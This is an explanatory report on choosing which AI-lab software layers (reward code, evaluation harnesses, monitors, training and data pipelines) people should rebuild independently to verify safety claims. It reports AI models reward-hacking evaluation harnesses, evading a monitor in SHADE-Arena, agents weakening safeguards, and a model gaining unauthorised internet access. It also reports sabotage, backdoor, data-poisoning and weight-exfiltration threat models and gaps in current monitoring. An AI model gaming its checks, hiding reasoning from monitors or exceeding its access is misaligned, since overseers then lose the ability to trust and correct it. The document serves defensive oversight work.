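A developer can't lower the level by arguing that a bug is unlikely. The number of objectives drops by only nine from Level A to Level C, although at the higher levels someone other than the author must verify more of the work. It then drops by 36 from Level C to Level D. An examiner choosing layers could likewise start by separating those whose failure could do serious harm from the rest. Fine distinctions within the serious group matter less.

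The FAA's guidance also supports the criterion about change. A developer who wants to reuse approved software on another aircraft can rely on the original approval if the software has an acceptable level and service history and needs no modification. If it needs modification, the developer has to analyse what the change affects and verify that the software still works. A company could likewise let a layer's earlier pass in a rebuild test stand until someone substantially changes the layer.

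DO-178C is a precedent for deciding what to test by how serious a failure would be. The rebuild test needs a separate justification, because DO-178C covers developing and checking software and doesn't require anyone to rebuild a working program from scratch.

### Starting from threats

Both of these methods start with a part and identify the harm it could cause. An examiner can also start with a harm that someone might cause deliberately and trace it back to the layers involved. This can find layers that rarely fail by accident but would be useful to an attacker.

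Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists such harms. The company published it in April for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, which Anthropic staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The assessment covers harmful actions the model might take on its own and excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

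The assessment covers six pathways. The model could do consistently poor work on safety research, or sabotage a few important pieces of it. It could put backdoors in code or poison the training data of future models. It could copy its weights to an outside server and run there, or run an unmonitored copy of itself on the company's own machines.

A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets someone bypass a program's protections later. Anthropic is concerned about backdoors that later models could find easily but people could not. Such backdoors would do the most damage in the layers that restrict what agents can do, such as access controls, the closed environments where agents run code, and monitoring. Reviewers at Anthropic check security-relevant code much more consistently than early research code, so research code that has since become part of an important system may need closer review.

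A rebuild would be of limited help in finding a backdoor. The original and the rebuilt version could match on every test, because a layer with a backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the backdoor. The company would still gain a replacement that no AI had written, and staff who know the layer well enough to recognise code that doesn't belong there.

The risk of poisoned training data is a reason to test the code that generates, filters and delivers text for training. Anthropic runs automatic filters over "much, but not all" of its training data and has people check samples. It expects these measures to catch large amounts of suspicious data, but they are less likely to catch a small amount that someone adds after the filters have run. Anthropic also usually applies less strict filters to the data it uses to train its monitors.

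This makes the path between the filter and the training program more important than it looks. The code there mostly copies files, and a team doing a failure analysis would probably rate a failure there as unlikely. A boundary test could compute a fingerprint of each file (a short number that changes if the contents do) as it leaves the filter, and compare it with a second fingerprint taken just before training. Rebuilding the filter alone would miss any tampering after the files leave it.

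The other pathways also suggest layers to test. A model sabotaging safety research could alter a few important experiments to reverse their results, so evaluation harnesses and experiment code are candidates for testing. An unmonitored copy would need an inference engine and computing time, so the tools that track who is using the company's chips matter too.

These are one company's judgments about one model, and Anthropic says the range of such risks is poorly understood. Accidents remain a concern in many of the same places. While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thought these errors were tolerable at the model's level of ability, but said the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable models.

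### Finding out who still does the work

Learning whether people still work on a layer by hand is harder than it seems. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October 2026, agents succeeded without human help in 79 percent of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These estimates don't establish that people still write the inference engine by hand or that they have handed over monitoring.

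A success rate covers only the tasks people gave to agents. Suppose a team has 100 inference tasks and 100 monitoring tasks, and gives agents 80 of the inference tasks and 20 of the monitoring tasks. At OpenAI's rates, the agents would finish 20 inference tasks and about 16 monitoring tasks unaided. They would be doing more of the inference work than of the monitoring work, despite their much lower success rate on inference. In many of the 60 inference tasks they didn't finish unaided, an agent might still have written nearly all the code before a person stepped in to fix it.

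"Monitoring" here means watching a training run for problems, such as a sudden rise in loss. The figure does not cover who writes the software that watches a finished model in use.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. The unaided success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign, so part of the rise could come from people learning which tasks to keep for themselves.

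A measure of who leads the work is closer to what an examiner needs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes one. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

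*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them on a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No category reached full autonomy, but more than 90 percent of the work was at the level of collaboration or above.

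Some of the 378 categories may correspond closely to single layers, which would make them very useful for choosing a scope, but the overall average hides them. Company-wide shares of AI-written code have the same weakness, because a small layer that people write entirely by hand would hardly affect them. Another reason for caution is that Claude helped rate its own contribution. For a rebuild test, the examiner would do better to find out who wrote each of the layer's last few dozen substantial changes, how much help they had, and when someone last repaired the layer without AI.

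### What AI assistance does to skill

Leaving the work to AI would matter less if people learned just as much by supervising it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with a randomised trial at Anthropic. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several activities at once. Half had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions if asked, and the other half worked without AI.

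Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. In one they wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and in the other they retrieved records and dealt with missing ones. Both groups then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the ideas behind the library.

The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one trial in a hundred (p = 0.01). Anthropic's summary gives the averages as 50 and 67 percent, a slightly wider gap. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and learned from fixing them. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.391).

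Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65 percent, close to the average for the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose how to use the assistant, the more careful learners may have been the ones who preferred to ask about concepts.

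The trial tested how people learn something new, so it is most relevant to layers that change quickly. It can't show how fast an experienced engineer forgets. When an agent rewrites a layer around an unfamiliar library, the staff who approve the result may never learn how the new version works, however well they knew the old one. Experience may not prevent this, since participants without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary calls them mostly junior. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so the lasting effect is unknown. Today's agents do far more of the work than the trial's chat assistant did, and Shen and Tamkin expected this to make the loss of learning greater.

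In their first pilot, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers gave stricter instructions in the second, and about 25 percent still did. The problem stopped only after they moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check recordings of participants' screens. Engineers whose employer is judging them may be at least as tempted, so the examiner in a rebuild test should record screens or cut off access to AI tools, preferably both.

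### Two layers scored

The illustrative scores below compare a tokenizer with an evaluation harness at an imaginary company, on a scale from 1 to 3 where 3 is the strongest reason to test.

| Criterion | Tokenizer | Evaluation harness |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2: the model learns less well | 3: a dangerous ability looks absent |
| Difficulty of noticing | 2: most faults garble text, but a doubled start marker does not | 3: a wrong score looks like any other score |
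| Dependents | 3: every layer that handles tokens | 1: only the decision to release |
| Rate of change | 1: fixed once training starts | 3: new tests for every release |
| Lack of human practice | 2: unknown | 2: unknown |

The harness scores higher than the tokenizer whether the examiner adds the scores (12 against 10) or multiplies them (54 against 24). But if this company seldom changes its harness, so that the harness scores 1 for change, the sums are equal at 10 and the tokenizer has the higher product (24 against 18), even though a faulty harness could hide a dangerous ability just as well as before.

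A safer rule is to compare severity first, then the difficulty of noticing, and to use the number of dependents only to break ties. The harness then ranks first in both versions of the example. The rate of change would decide how soon to repeat a test that staff have passed. The company should resolve the two unknowns about human practice before it settles the scope. If it found that its engineers had written the current harness by hand a month ago, the examiner could leave the harness out this time, despite its high severity, and spend the hours on a layer whose result is harder to predict.

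## Should reward code, evaluation harnesses and monitoring come first?

Reward code, evaluation harnesses and monitoring should usually come first if a company runs a rebuild test to check safety claims, because all three are safety-critical and can fail silently. Rebuilding all of this software would take too long, because a large developer trains its models on many kinds of task and each can have its own scoring code. But the failures companies have reported point to a few small pieces, which people could rebuild in days.

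### How a grader comes to see the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, the training program stores each attempt, also called an episode or trajectory, as a record. An agent's record holds the task, several stretches of reasoning, the commands the agent ran, their results, and the final answer. The reward code picks out the parts the grader should see, joins them into one text, adds scoring instructions, and sends the result to the grader. The grader may be a simple program that runs tests, or another language model. The reward code then reads the score from the grader's reply.

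A developer may want the grader to receive the commands and the answer but not the chain of thought. Ordinary mistakes can let the chain of thought through. Suppose an engineer writes code that deletes everything between the markers that open and close the reasoning. If the model runs out of space before it writes the closing marker, the code finds no complete pair and deletes nothing. If an agent reasons again after each command, code that deletes only the first stretch of reasoning will pass on the others. If someone renames the field that holds the reasoning, a filter that looks for the old name removes nothing. The grader still returns a plausible score in each case, so nobody gets an error message.

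Reinforcement learning changes a model's reasoning even when the grader is given only the answer, because training makes the whole of a successful attempt more likely, including its chain of thought. With such a grader, two attempts with the same answer get the same score, however differently the model reasoned. A grader that also scores the chain of thought can give them different scores.

For example, a model is asked twice which way to tighten a left pedal and answers "anticlockwise" both times. Its reasoning includes "I'm guessing, but I'll sound certain" only in the first attempt. A grader that sees only the answers gives both attempts 8, while one that also sees the reasoning might give them 6 and 8. GRPO, the method in Stanford's course, compares each attempt's score with the average. When the scores are 6 and 8, the average is 7, so training would make the first attempt less likely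 and the second more likely, and the model may keep guessing but stop stating this in its reasoning.

This matters because monitors read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more advanced model on coding tasks. The monitor did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) warns that this advantage may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

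### The errors at Anthropic

Anthropic reported in its April 2026 risk update that a technical error gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The affected training environments, which are tasks packaged with their scoring, all involved using graphical interfaces, office work, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives the 8 percent figure only for Mythos Preview.

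Anthropic had already found a much smaller error in Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, a report on its abilities and safety, the reward signal took reasoning into account in fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes. Most of these episodes came late in training, and all involved a simulated user who asked for long reports on topics related to misuse. The larger error affected the same model, but the system card mentions only the smaller one, so finding it evidently didn't lead Anthropic to the other.

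Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describes an older case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood argues that the small error in Opus 4.6 should have led Anthropic to change its process. But it doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because the company's risk report relied little on being able to monitor reasoning.

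Nobody knows how much the larger error changed Mythos Preview, but Anthropic thinks it may have made the model somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8 percent of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0 percent for earlier models. Another possible cause is that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on transcripts from earlier Claude models, in a chain that goes back to models with an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Filters that could read the reasoning selected some of those transcripts, and a test that covered only reward code would miss those filters.

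### OpenAI's disclosure

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of the training of several released models. The company had built a system to detect such exposure automatically and run it over past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of trajectories. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions.

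Redwood commented on a draft and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence were that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that its monitorability score did not change, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

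Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern that the disclosure would otherwise have caused. It put the chance that the training had taught the models to stop mentioning misaligned goals, or similar things, at perhaps 3 percent. To show how that could escape notice, it imagined a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1 percent of the affected trajectories and gets a lower score each time. The share of all trajectories would be

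0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015,

or 15 in a million. (Redwood's post puts it ten times higher, apparently through a slip.) Such rare cases would hardly change the average grade or the monitorability score, but training runs are so large that they might still be enough to teach the model to keep quiet. OpenAI's experiments make this less likely. The company deliberately exposed reasoning to graders, in all but one experiment on more samples than in any of the released models, and the properties it measured did not change. Redwood accepts this for those properties but thinks that rare admissions of bad intentions could respond differently.

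Redwood also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake. Models can pick up uninformative reasoning from the earlier models whose outputs they train on, and training on answers alone can change how a model reasons. Either could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading. Even a perfect rebuild of the reward code would therefore not establish that a model's reasoning is informative, though it could support the narrower claim that the grader received the inputs the company says it did.

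### Rebuilding the code that prepares the grader's input

Participants should rebuild the code that turns a stored record into text for the grader. They receive a written policy, a description of the record format and stored episodes from every training environment, but not the existing code. The policy might say, for example, that the grader sees the task, the commands, their results and the final answer, but never the reasoning. Participants then write a function that takes a record and returns the exact text the grader should receive. One engineer could probably do this in a day or two if the environments share a record format.

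The examiner runs both versions on the same episodes and compares the texts rather than the scores, because a language model may score the same text differently from one run to the next. Reasoning that appears only in the existing version's text is a leak.

The episodes should include awkward ones, such as an attempt that stops mid-reasoning. Some will expose gaps in the policy. For example, Mythos Preview occasionally writes reasoning-like text in the part of a reply that users see, and it isn't obvious whether a grader should see that text. If the policy doesn't cover this, two participants may make different choices, and the company will learn that it has to decide. The policy itself seems to have been unclear for Opus 4, and someone who had to write the code from it would probably have asked for clarification.

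Redwood suggests a further check that needs no second version of the code. The examiner copies a stored episode, changes only the reasoning in the copy, runs the reward code on both, and sees whether the scores differ. If the grader is a language model, a difference counts only when it exceeds the variation between repeated scores of the same text.

If the reward code penalises long attempts and counts the reasoning towards their length, replacing the reasoning with other text of the same length will not change the score. The examiner should therefore also try deleting the reasoning, doubling its length, and adding an admission of cheating. Detecting weak effects requires many episodes. If repeated scores of the same text have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average difference over n pairs has a standard error of √(2/n). That is about 0.14 points with 100 pairs and 0.014 with 10,000,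 so even the larger sample could miss a shift of 0.01.

A simpler check avoids this noise. The examiner puts a unique nonsense word into the reasoning and searches for it in the text sent to the grader. This check can miss a leak if the code summarises the record first, because the summary may drop the word but keep the substance of the reasoning.

None of these checks would show that the scoring is sensible. When Anthropic tested its training monitors on realistic examples of cheating by models, the monitors detected about 90 percent. The cases they did not reliably catch included attempts that completed only the graded part of a task, and one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Participants who rebuilt the reward code from the same specification would probably reproduce both weaknesses.

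### How a harness changes a score

An evaluation harness can give the same model very different scores, depending on how it formats questions and parses the replies. It may send a question on its own or after several solved examples. If it leaves out the conversation template used in the model's training, the model might continue the question instead of answering it.

The harness then has to find the answer in the reply. Suppose the question is how many spokes three wheels have, and the model writes, "3 wheels with 32 spokes each have 96 spokes." A harness that takes the first number wrongly records 3. One that takes the last number correctly records 96, but it would wrongly record 100 if the model added "so buy 100".

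With multiple-choice questions, some harnesses don't ask for a written reply. They calculate how probable the model finds each option and choose the highest. Imagine that one option has two tokens, each with probability 0.3, and another has five tokens, each with probability 0.6. The total probabilities are

0.3² = 0.09 and 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078,

so the short option wins. If the harness instead uses the average probability per token, to avoid favouring short answers, the long option wins by 0.6 to 0.3. The model hasn't changed, but its answer has.

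Rules for combining results can matter even more. A model that solves a task in 30 percent of independent attempts scores 30 percent with one attempt, but about 83 percent (1 − 0.7⁵) with five attempts if any success counts. The way the harness counts refusals also changes the score. If a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 50, it scores 20 percent when refusals count as failures and 40 percent when the harness leaves them out.

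Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 gives a real example. Anthropic looked for tests on which later versions of the model did clearly worse than earlier ones, because a model hiding dangerous abilities might show this pattern. It found eight among about 200. On three tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the later versions scored low because they often refused, while a version without the training to refuse harmful requests scored highly. On a cybersecurity test, the drop appeared only when the harness gave the model a short context (the amount of text it can work with at once). Someone who saw only these four low scores could have concluded that the model lacked abilities it had.

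In a harness rebuild, participants should first produce the exact prompt for each question, then extract answers from stored replies and calculate the score. Checking each stage separately shows where a disagreement began. The specification must state how to handle refusals, truncated replies and repeated attempts.

### When a model exploits the harness

Models can also find faults in a harness that its developers missed. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of incidents from system cards, describes a test in which Mythos Preview had to speed up a program that trains a language model. The model found a function that ran outside the timed section and moved the computation there. The timed section was then little more than a lookup, so the score rose even though training was no faster. In another test, the model found the data the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on that data.

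A flaw in evaluation code also affected a well-known claim about the speed of GPU kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) described a Sakana AI system in which language models write and improve kernels. The paper reported that across 250 tasks the system's kernels ran a median of 1.34 times as fast as PyTorch's ordinary versions, and that one ran 381 times as fast. After outside users tested the kernels, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

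An exploit of this kind can be very simple. A harness runs the reference version, releases the memory that holds its result, and then gives the new kernel the same memory for its output without clearing it. A kernel that does nothing leaves the correct answer there, so it passes and is extremely fast. The harness can prevent this by filling the output memory with an invalid value before each run.

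People who know the hardware can also check whether a claimed speed is possible. The operation in the 381-fold result, instance normalization, has to read its whole input and write an output of the same size. With 1 gigabyte of input, it has to move at least 2 gigabytes, which takes at least about 0.67 milliseconds on a chip with a main memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes per second. If PyTorch takes 2 milliseconds, a correct kernel can be at most about three times as fast.

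A second harness, written by someone who hasn't seen the first, would probably handle memory or timing differently, and the suspicious results might then disappear, though both authors could make the same mistake. The examiner should also give each harness a few fake solutions, such as a kernel that writes nothing, and confirm that it rejects them.

### Rebuilding the monitoring software

A monitoring system usually includes an AI model that reads what other models do, and software that decides what the monitoring model reads and who receives the results. A rebuild test can supply the AI model as part of the trusted base and ask people to write the software. In April 2026, Anthropic used monitors based on Opus 4.6 to read a large sample of its internal AI use. A second stage removed common false alarms and summarised what remained, and researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week.

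Anthropic tested part of this system much as a rebuild test would. It mixed five transcripts from an exercise in which staff acted as attackers into one day's traffic, and the second stage forwarded four of them. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 40 successes out of 50, the range would narrow to about 66 to 90 percent.

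A test should follow an alert all the way to a person, as two incidents show. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first monitoring stage flagged both incidents, but neither alert reached a researcher, probably because the second stage focused on more dangerous kinds of behaviour. Anthropic also updates the second stage's filters regularly without measuring how many genuine cases each change removes. An examiner could run the same planted cases after every update and count how many reach a person.

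The planted cases should be as long as real ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, the newer version of its monitor caught 87 percent of bad transcripts when they were shown alone, but only 63 percent when 200,000 tokens of harmless text came first.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported on 20 October 2026 that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Staff therefore need a way to check whether monitoring is still complete. Participants could write a small program that counts the agents' actions in the servers' own logs and compares the total with the number the monitor received. The program should run where the agents cannot change it.

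A monitor can run correctly and still have nothing useful to read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) describes some likely causes. As models get better at predicting text, they can do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over what they write. A monitor that passed on last year's logs may do worse on a new model, so the examiner should plant test cases from the current model.

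### Are audits cheaper?

For finding graders that see the chain of thought, audits are much cheaper. Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the larger error in a few person-hours, by reading the exact grader input for 100 random episodes. Building a process that would catch most faulty environments before training might have taken a couple of person-weeks. Redwood calls its account of what went wrong speculation, but the arithmetic supports the first estimate. If a share s of episodes is affected, the chance that n random samples include at least one is

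1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance of finding one in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 percent, as for Mythos Preview | 99.98 percent | 36 |
| 1.5 percent, as for GPT-5.4 Thinking | 78 percent | 199 |
| 0.01 percent, the upper limit for the smaller Opus 4.6 error | 1 percent | about 30,000 |

These figures assume that the person reading the samples knows that reasoning shouldn't be there. They also show why the small error was much harder to find. Sampling more heavily from the end of training would have helped. So would sampling each environment separately, because a leak that is rare overall may affect every episode in one environment.

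A one-off rebuild of the input code would probably cost less than Redwood's preventive process, but it would not cover environments added later. A company should therefore read a sample and then automate the check, whether or not it plans a rebuild test.

Audits can also miss problems. Anthropic examined its environments before training Mythos Preview and fixed numerous problems, but it has not measured how well the process works, and some faulty environments got through. An audit can also omit relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns evaluations in which Claude was told it had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed a set of transcripts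 from evaluations that also had internet access. Staff came across that set while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in it. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious.

A rebuild of the scoring code would not have revealed the internet connection either. To find it, participants would have had to rebuild the whole test environment from its written description, and even then they might have set up the network correctly without anyone checking the original. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the original environment would have been quicker.

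The case for a rebuild is strongest where an audit depends on software that nobody has checked independently. If a company relies on an automatic scanner to find reasoning in graders' inputs, a fault in the scanner can make every training run look clean. The scanner is also much smaller than the environments it examines. People could write a second scanner from the policy, run both on episodes with planted leaks, and investigate every episode where the two disagree.

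## Which parts of the training code fail without anyone noticing?

The best candidates for a rebuild in the training code are the optimizer and the code that spreads the work over many GPUs. Faults in either can go unnoticed for days or even months because the loss keeps falling at a believable rate. Data pipelines, tokenizers, model code and checkpoints can also fail silently, but short checks find many of those faults, so a rebuild would add less.

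### Why the loss can fall while the code is wrong

Engineers judge a training run largely by its loss, and faulty code can lower the loss too. Suppose that the optimizer subtracts ηd from the weights, where η is the learning rate and d is whatever direction the code has computed. For a small step, the loss changes by about

ΔL ≈ −η(g · d).

Here g is the correct gradient, and g · d means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The loss falls whenever that sum is positive. For a model with two weights and a correct gradient of (3, 4), a correct step has d = (3, 4), which gives a sum of 25. If the code never updates the second weight, d is (3, 0) and the sum is 9. The loss still falls, but at about a third of the proper rate, and engineers can't tell that anything is wrong unless they know the proper rate.

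An experiment at Amazon shows how much a check on the loss can miss. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that changes the settings of training jobs to make them faster, without human involvement in the search. A separate program rejects any setting known to alter what the model learns. It also compares the loss at the first training step with the original job's, and rejects the setting if the two differ by more than 5 percent. To see what this would catch, the researchers ran jobs with known faults in the code.

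| Fault | Change in the first loss | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Model learns to predict the wrong token, one place off | +190 to +872 percent | Yes |
| One term of the attention step left out | +151 percent | Yes |
| Part of the gradient never summed across GPUs | 0.00 percent | No |
| Gradients of some weights summed instead of averaged | 0.00 percent | No |
| Extra loss term that balances work within the model set to zero | 0.00 percent | No |
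| Choice of which tokens count towards the loss, one place off | +2.0 percent | No |

The training program computes the first loss before the optimizer changes any weights, so checking this loss can't reveal a fault in the update. The researchers tested fourteen cases by trying some of the faults on several models. The check caught the five that changed the forward pass and missed the other nine.

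Running a few more steps didn't help. At the second step, eight of the nine missed faults had changed the loss by at most 0.05 percent. After that, correct runs of the same job could differ by as much as 16.5 percent, so a strict limit on the difference would have rejected good runs. Nine cases is a small sample, though. The learning rate was also tiny in the opening steps, so a longer run might have exposed some of the faults.

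### Loud failures

Failures that interrupt training are much easier to count than failures nobody notices. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Software handled nearly all of the restarts.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer count, covering 778,135 training jobs over three months. Its incident table adds up to 39,687 failures with a clear error message or exit code, 6,096 "implicit" failures without one, and 9,582 times people stopped a job to change its code or data. Errors from CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, made up 36 percent of all incidents. For failures with a clear message, ByteDance's engineers typically had a signal within about a minute and located the fault in 2 to 15 minutes.

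The implicit failures took longer to diagnose. One hung job needed more than an hour and a half of manual diagnosis, and finding GPUs that occasionally produced wrong results took over eight hours of stress testing. Nearly all of the implicit failures were jobs that hung (5,506), and the rest were jobs that slowed down or whose loss became an invalid number, so someone would eventually notice any of them. The table has no row for a run with a normal loss but wrong weights, because nobody would have known to record an incident.

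One reason not to devote much of a rebuild test to crash handling is that a company with records like ByteDance's already knows how well its recovery works, at least while the automatic tools are running. ByteDance's system kept one three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97 percent of the time.

### What the bug studies can and cannot tell

Two studies from 2025 classified bugs in the same three frameworks for training on many GPUs: Microsoft's DeepSpeed, Nvidia's Megatron-LM, and Colossal-AI. The studies used different kinds of bug report, so they complement each other.

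*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examines 308 resolved bug reports, each linked to a change in the framework's code. DeepSpeed supplied 168, Colossal-AI 131 and Megatron-LM only 9. Two researchers labelled each bug's symptom and cause, and a third settled disagreements. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality and build failures (the software doesn't install or compile). The leading causes were misused programming interfaces, incorrect implementation, configuration errors and missing input checks.

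The category in that study closest to a silent failure is "incorrect functionality", in which the program runs normally but produces wrong output. Some of these bugs are easy to spot, as when a model gives different answers to the same input with the same random seed. Others are less obvious, such as a data loader in Colossal-AI that kept returning the same prompts. Almost every cause could produce any of the four most common symptoms, so a symptom is little help in finding the faulty layer. About half of the fixes (48 percent) changed no more than ten lines.

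Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, examined 849 reports and left out those that developers resolved by changing the framework itself. The remaining reports mostly describe problems people had using the software. The researchers sorted these reports into 34 symptoms and 28 root causes, across five stages of work.

| Stage | Share of reports |
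|---|---|
| Installing and importing the software | 24.7 percent |
| Setting up communication between devices | 9.3 percent |
| Preparing data and model | 6.0 percent |
| Training and evaluation | 49.8 percent |
| Inference | 10.1 percent |

In training and evaluation, the most common causes were wrong settings (25.5 percent) and incompatible components (18.9 percent). Numerical or algorithmic problems caused 11.6 percent and flawed code 11.1 percent. Checkpoint failures made up 3.8 percent of the symptoms at this stage.

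None of the 34 symptoms distinguishes silent failures from loud ones. Ranking layers by these shares would be a mistake because both studies start from reports, and people only report what they have noticed. The 6 percent for data and model preparation could mean that this code rarely fails, or that people rarely notice when it does.

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on silent errors and examines 88 with known causes, drawn from bug reports, forums and industrial papers. Users' own code and the training framework each accounted for 32 percent, mathematical operations and hardware for 12 percent each, and the compiler for 8 percent. This isn't a random sample either, because the researchers preferred well-documented cases. Still, almost two thirds of the faults were in code that ordinary engineers write, well above the vendor's software, so people could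 realistically rebuild those layers.

### The data pipeline

A model can predict its training text well even when the pipeline has delivered the wrong text. If the pipeline keeps delivering the same few documents, the loss may fall faster than it should, because the model is memorising them. Jiang and colleagues reproduced one such case, in which several processes load data in parallel and are supposed to make different random choices, but all start from the same random seed and fetch identical data. With four processes, a batch of 32 texts would contain only eight different ones.

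An examiner can find such faults by logging which documents enter each batch and counting repeats. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) teaches a stricter rule in its course on training language models, which is that the same seed, data files and weights must give the same batch on every process in every run. Engineers make this possible by fixing the exact versions of the code, the tokenizer and the list of data files.

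Deliberate tampering is much harder to find. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many harmful documents it takes to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

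For the 13-billion-weight models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. The models wrote normally when the trigger was absent, so neither the loss nor an ordinary evaluation would reveal the backdoor. Smaller experiments on later stages of training gave a similar result for a more worrying backdoor, which made a model comply with harmful requests.

These results may not apply to commercial models, which have far more than 13 billion weights, or to behaviours that are harder to teach than producing gibberish. In another experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

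Reading random samples is unlikely to catch 250 poisoned documents. If a training set of 260 billion tokens consists of documents of 1,000 tokens each, it holds 260 million documents, and someone who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a poisoned one. A rebuild wouldn't help either, since even a perfectly written new pipeline would pass the poisoned documents through to training. The company should spot-check this layer with counts of repeats, records of where each document came from, and fingerprints of the files after filtering and before training.

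### The tokenizer

A model can learn from almost any consistent way of cutting up text, so the loss falls even if the tokenizer applies its own rules wrongly. The average loss per token can even be lower than with a correct tokenizer. For example, if a correct tokenizer cuts "anticlockwise" into three tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and a faulty one cuts it into six with an average of 1.2, the total losses are 6.0 and 7.2. The second model predicts the word less well despite its lower average. Dividing each total by the word's 13 letters gives about 0.46 and 0.55, which ranks the models correctly.

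The closest documented case is a bug in an input processor, which prepares data for a model much as a tokenizer does. The processor for Pixtral, a model that accepts images as well as text, returned only the first item when it received several. Training therefore ignored much of the data but continued without an error. Jiang and colleagues caught the bug by comparing the number of items that went in with the number that came out.

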